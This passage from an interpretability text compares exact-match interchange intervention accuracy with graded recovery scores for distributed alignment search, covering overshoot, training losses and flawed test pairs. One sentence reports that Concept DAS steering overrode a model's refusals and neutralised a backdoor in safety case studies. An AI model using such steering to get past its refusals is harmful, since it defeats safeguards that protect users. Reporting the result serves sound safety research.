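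Swapping only along the direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis adds (0.85, 0.35) to the base activation, which raises the logit difference by 1.21. This changes the second coordinate, even though the base and source have the same value there. Swapping the remaining direction would add (0.15, −0.35), with an effect of −0.21, so the two effects sum to 1. The learned direction has a larger effect than swapping the full activation because it omits the remaining direction's negative effect. It does not isolate the variable any better than the first axis, which gives an effect of exactly 1.

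Cross-entropy rewards this, since a larger shift toward the expected output lowers the loss. To measure the effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS on tasks from six published sources, in 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They intervened on the last layer's activation at the last token, where swapping everything reproduces the source's output and recovery is exactly 100 percent. They then changed only the loss:

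| Training loss | Recovery (median for each model) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 164% to 300% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the source's output | 91% to 106% |

When the loss was the squared error from each pair's own target, the median result was within 3 percent of that target. These runs started from the same initial directions, so the excess comes mainly from the loss, not the network.

Exact match mostly hides how far a swap overshoots its target. If the target is +4, a swap that ends at +4 and one that ends at +12 both count as matches. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that IIA hides the overshoot on every pair where swapping the whole activation already gives the expected answer. On other pairs, the overshoot can turn a failure into a match. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that IIA also depends on the training loss.

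Recovery can also exceed 100 percent without training. In Pythia-410m, swapping the whole activation at two words of a film review recovered 120 percent of the effect at one layer and 122 percent at the next. It is therefore better to compare a trained intervention with a full swap at the same location than with 100 percent. Excluding the last layer, cross-entropy DAS recovered significantly more than the full swap at 16,489 of 18,221 locations in six small models.

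### Concept DAS

The Jensen–Shannon loss in the table comes from Concept DAS, which Bao and colleagues introduced in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (2026). They aim to steer a model's behaviour, and they argue that methods which maximise the probability of a desired output tend to overfit and sometimes produce unnatural text. Concept DAS keeps the swap from DAS but trains it to match the distribution of outputs that the counterfactual input would produce. On a large steering benchmark, it did not always outperform methods that optimise for preferred outputs, though it may gain more from larger models. In two safety case studies, it overrode a model's refusals and neutralised a backdoor while preserving general performance.

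Distribution matching removes the reward for overshooting, which is an improvement for hypothesis testing too. It fits a task like CausalGym's, where the expected output is the source's own answer. Testing the carry would require a different target. The source 30+47 produces a distribution centred on 77, but the swap should produce 32, so the researcher would have to use the network's output on a problem such as 17+15 as the target.

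### The case for exact match

Suppose a high-level model of addition predicts that the network will answer 32 after an interchange intervention. Exact match tests whether the network gives that answer. The metric also has the same meaning in every network, and each of the $n$ pairs can contribute at most $1/n$ to the score.

Graded scores can improve without any change in the model's behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks include sentences in which the base answer is always "ever", to which the models typically gave a probability of only 0.003 to 0.006. Lowering that probability from 0.005 to 0.00005 adds 4.6 to the logit difference, although the model was already unlikely to output "ever". In these tasks, lowering the word's probability accounted for 79 to 95 percent of the largest gain in log odds that the researchers could find.

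Small effects can also be misleading. At 4,300 of the locations inside the six small models, swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. DAS still moved the output at these locations by a median of 4 percent of the full effect. If the logit difference starts at −4 and the target is +4, a recovery of 4 percent brings it to −3.7. Exact match would count this as a failure, which seems right because the network does not appear to use the location.

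### The case for graded scores

Exact-match accuracy counts all failures equally. When Dalton's rotation for the carry produced eight matches in 64 pairs, the other 56 swaps might have had no effect, or they might have moved the output almost to the decision boundary. If they had no effect, it would make sense to look for the carry elsewhere in the network. If they came close, the carry might be spread over several token positions, with the swap reaching only one of them.

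A graded score can also be more precise on a small test set. With 64 pairs, IIA changes in steps of 1.6 points, and its standard error at eight matches is about 4 points. If recoveries vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their mean is 2.5 points. But this advantage disappears if a few pairs have tiny denominators. One pair with a recovery of 2,000 percent would raise the mean over 64 pairs by about 31 points. Tanyel and Ayvaz reduce this problem by dividing the mean shift by the mean target shift, so no pair has its own denominator. Reporting the median alongside the mean is another easy precaution.

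### When to report both

Both scores come from the same runs of the network, so reporting both takes almost no extra computation. Reporting both matters most when IIA is close to 0 or 100 percent, when the test set is small, or when the compared methods use different training losses. When IIA is near 0, recovery shows whether the swap had any partial effect. When IIA is near 100 percent, recovery shows whether the swap reproduced the network's usual behaviour or went far beyond it.

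Interchange intervention accuracy should remain the main score when the high-level model predicts an answer. Reports should also include recovery on the output-changing pairs, with the recovery from a full swap at the same location as a reference. If the high-level model predicts a number, as in the indirect-object task, squared error tests that prediction directly and exact match adds little.

### Graded scores on flawed pairs

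Changing the metric does not help if the pairs are flawed. In MIB's designed pair of 17+75 (base) and 11+71 (source), the expected output after swapping the carry is 82, which is also the source's own answer. If a swap copies the entire activation at the last token of the final layer, the network behaves exactly as it does on 11+71. With that run as the target, recovery is 100 percent and the divergence and squared error are both 0, so the swap gets a perfect score on every graded metric even though it has not isolated the carry.

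Leakage raises graded scores in much the same way. Suppose a rotation has a recovery of 90 percent on pairs whose inputs both appeared in its training data and 10 percent on all others. If three quarters of the test pairs are of the first kind, as in the shuffled split described earlier, the average recovery is 70 percent. CausalGym excludes training sentences from its test set, but it builds both sets from the same templates and word lists, so its scores are weak evidence of performance on new vocabulary.

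Stricter splits do not fix exact-match accuracy either. Testing on new entities removes the part of an effect that is specific to the training entities, but an overshoot that all entities share remains. On RAVEL's test prompts, cross-entropy DAS exceeded the full effect in 223 of the 224 task-model combinations where some direction could exceed it.
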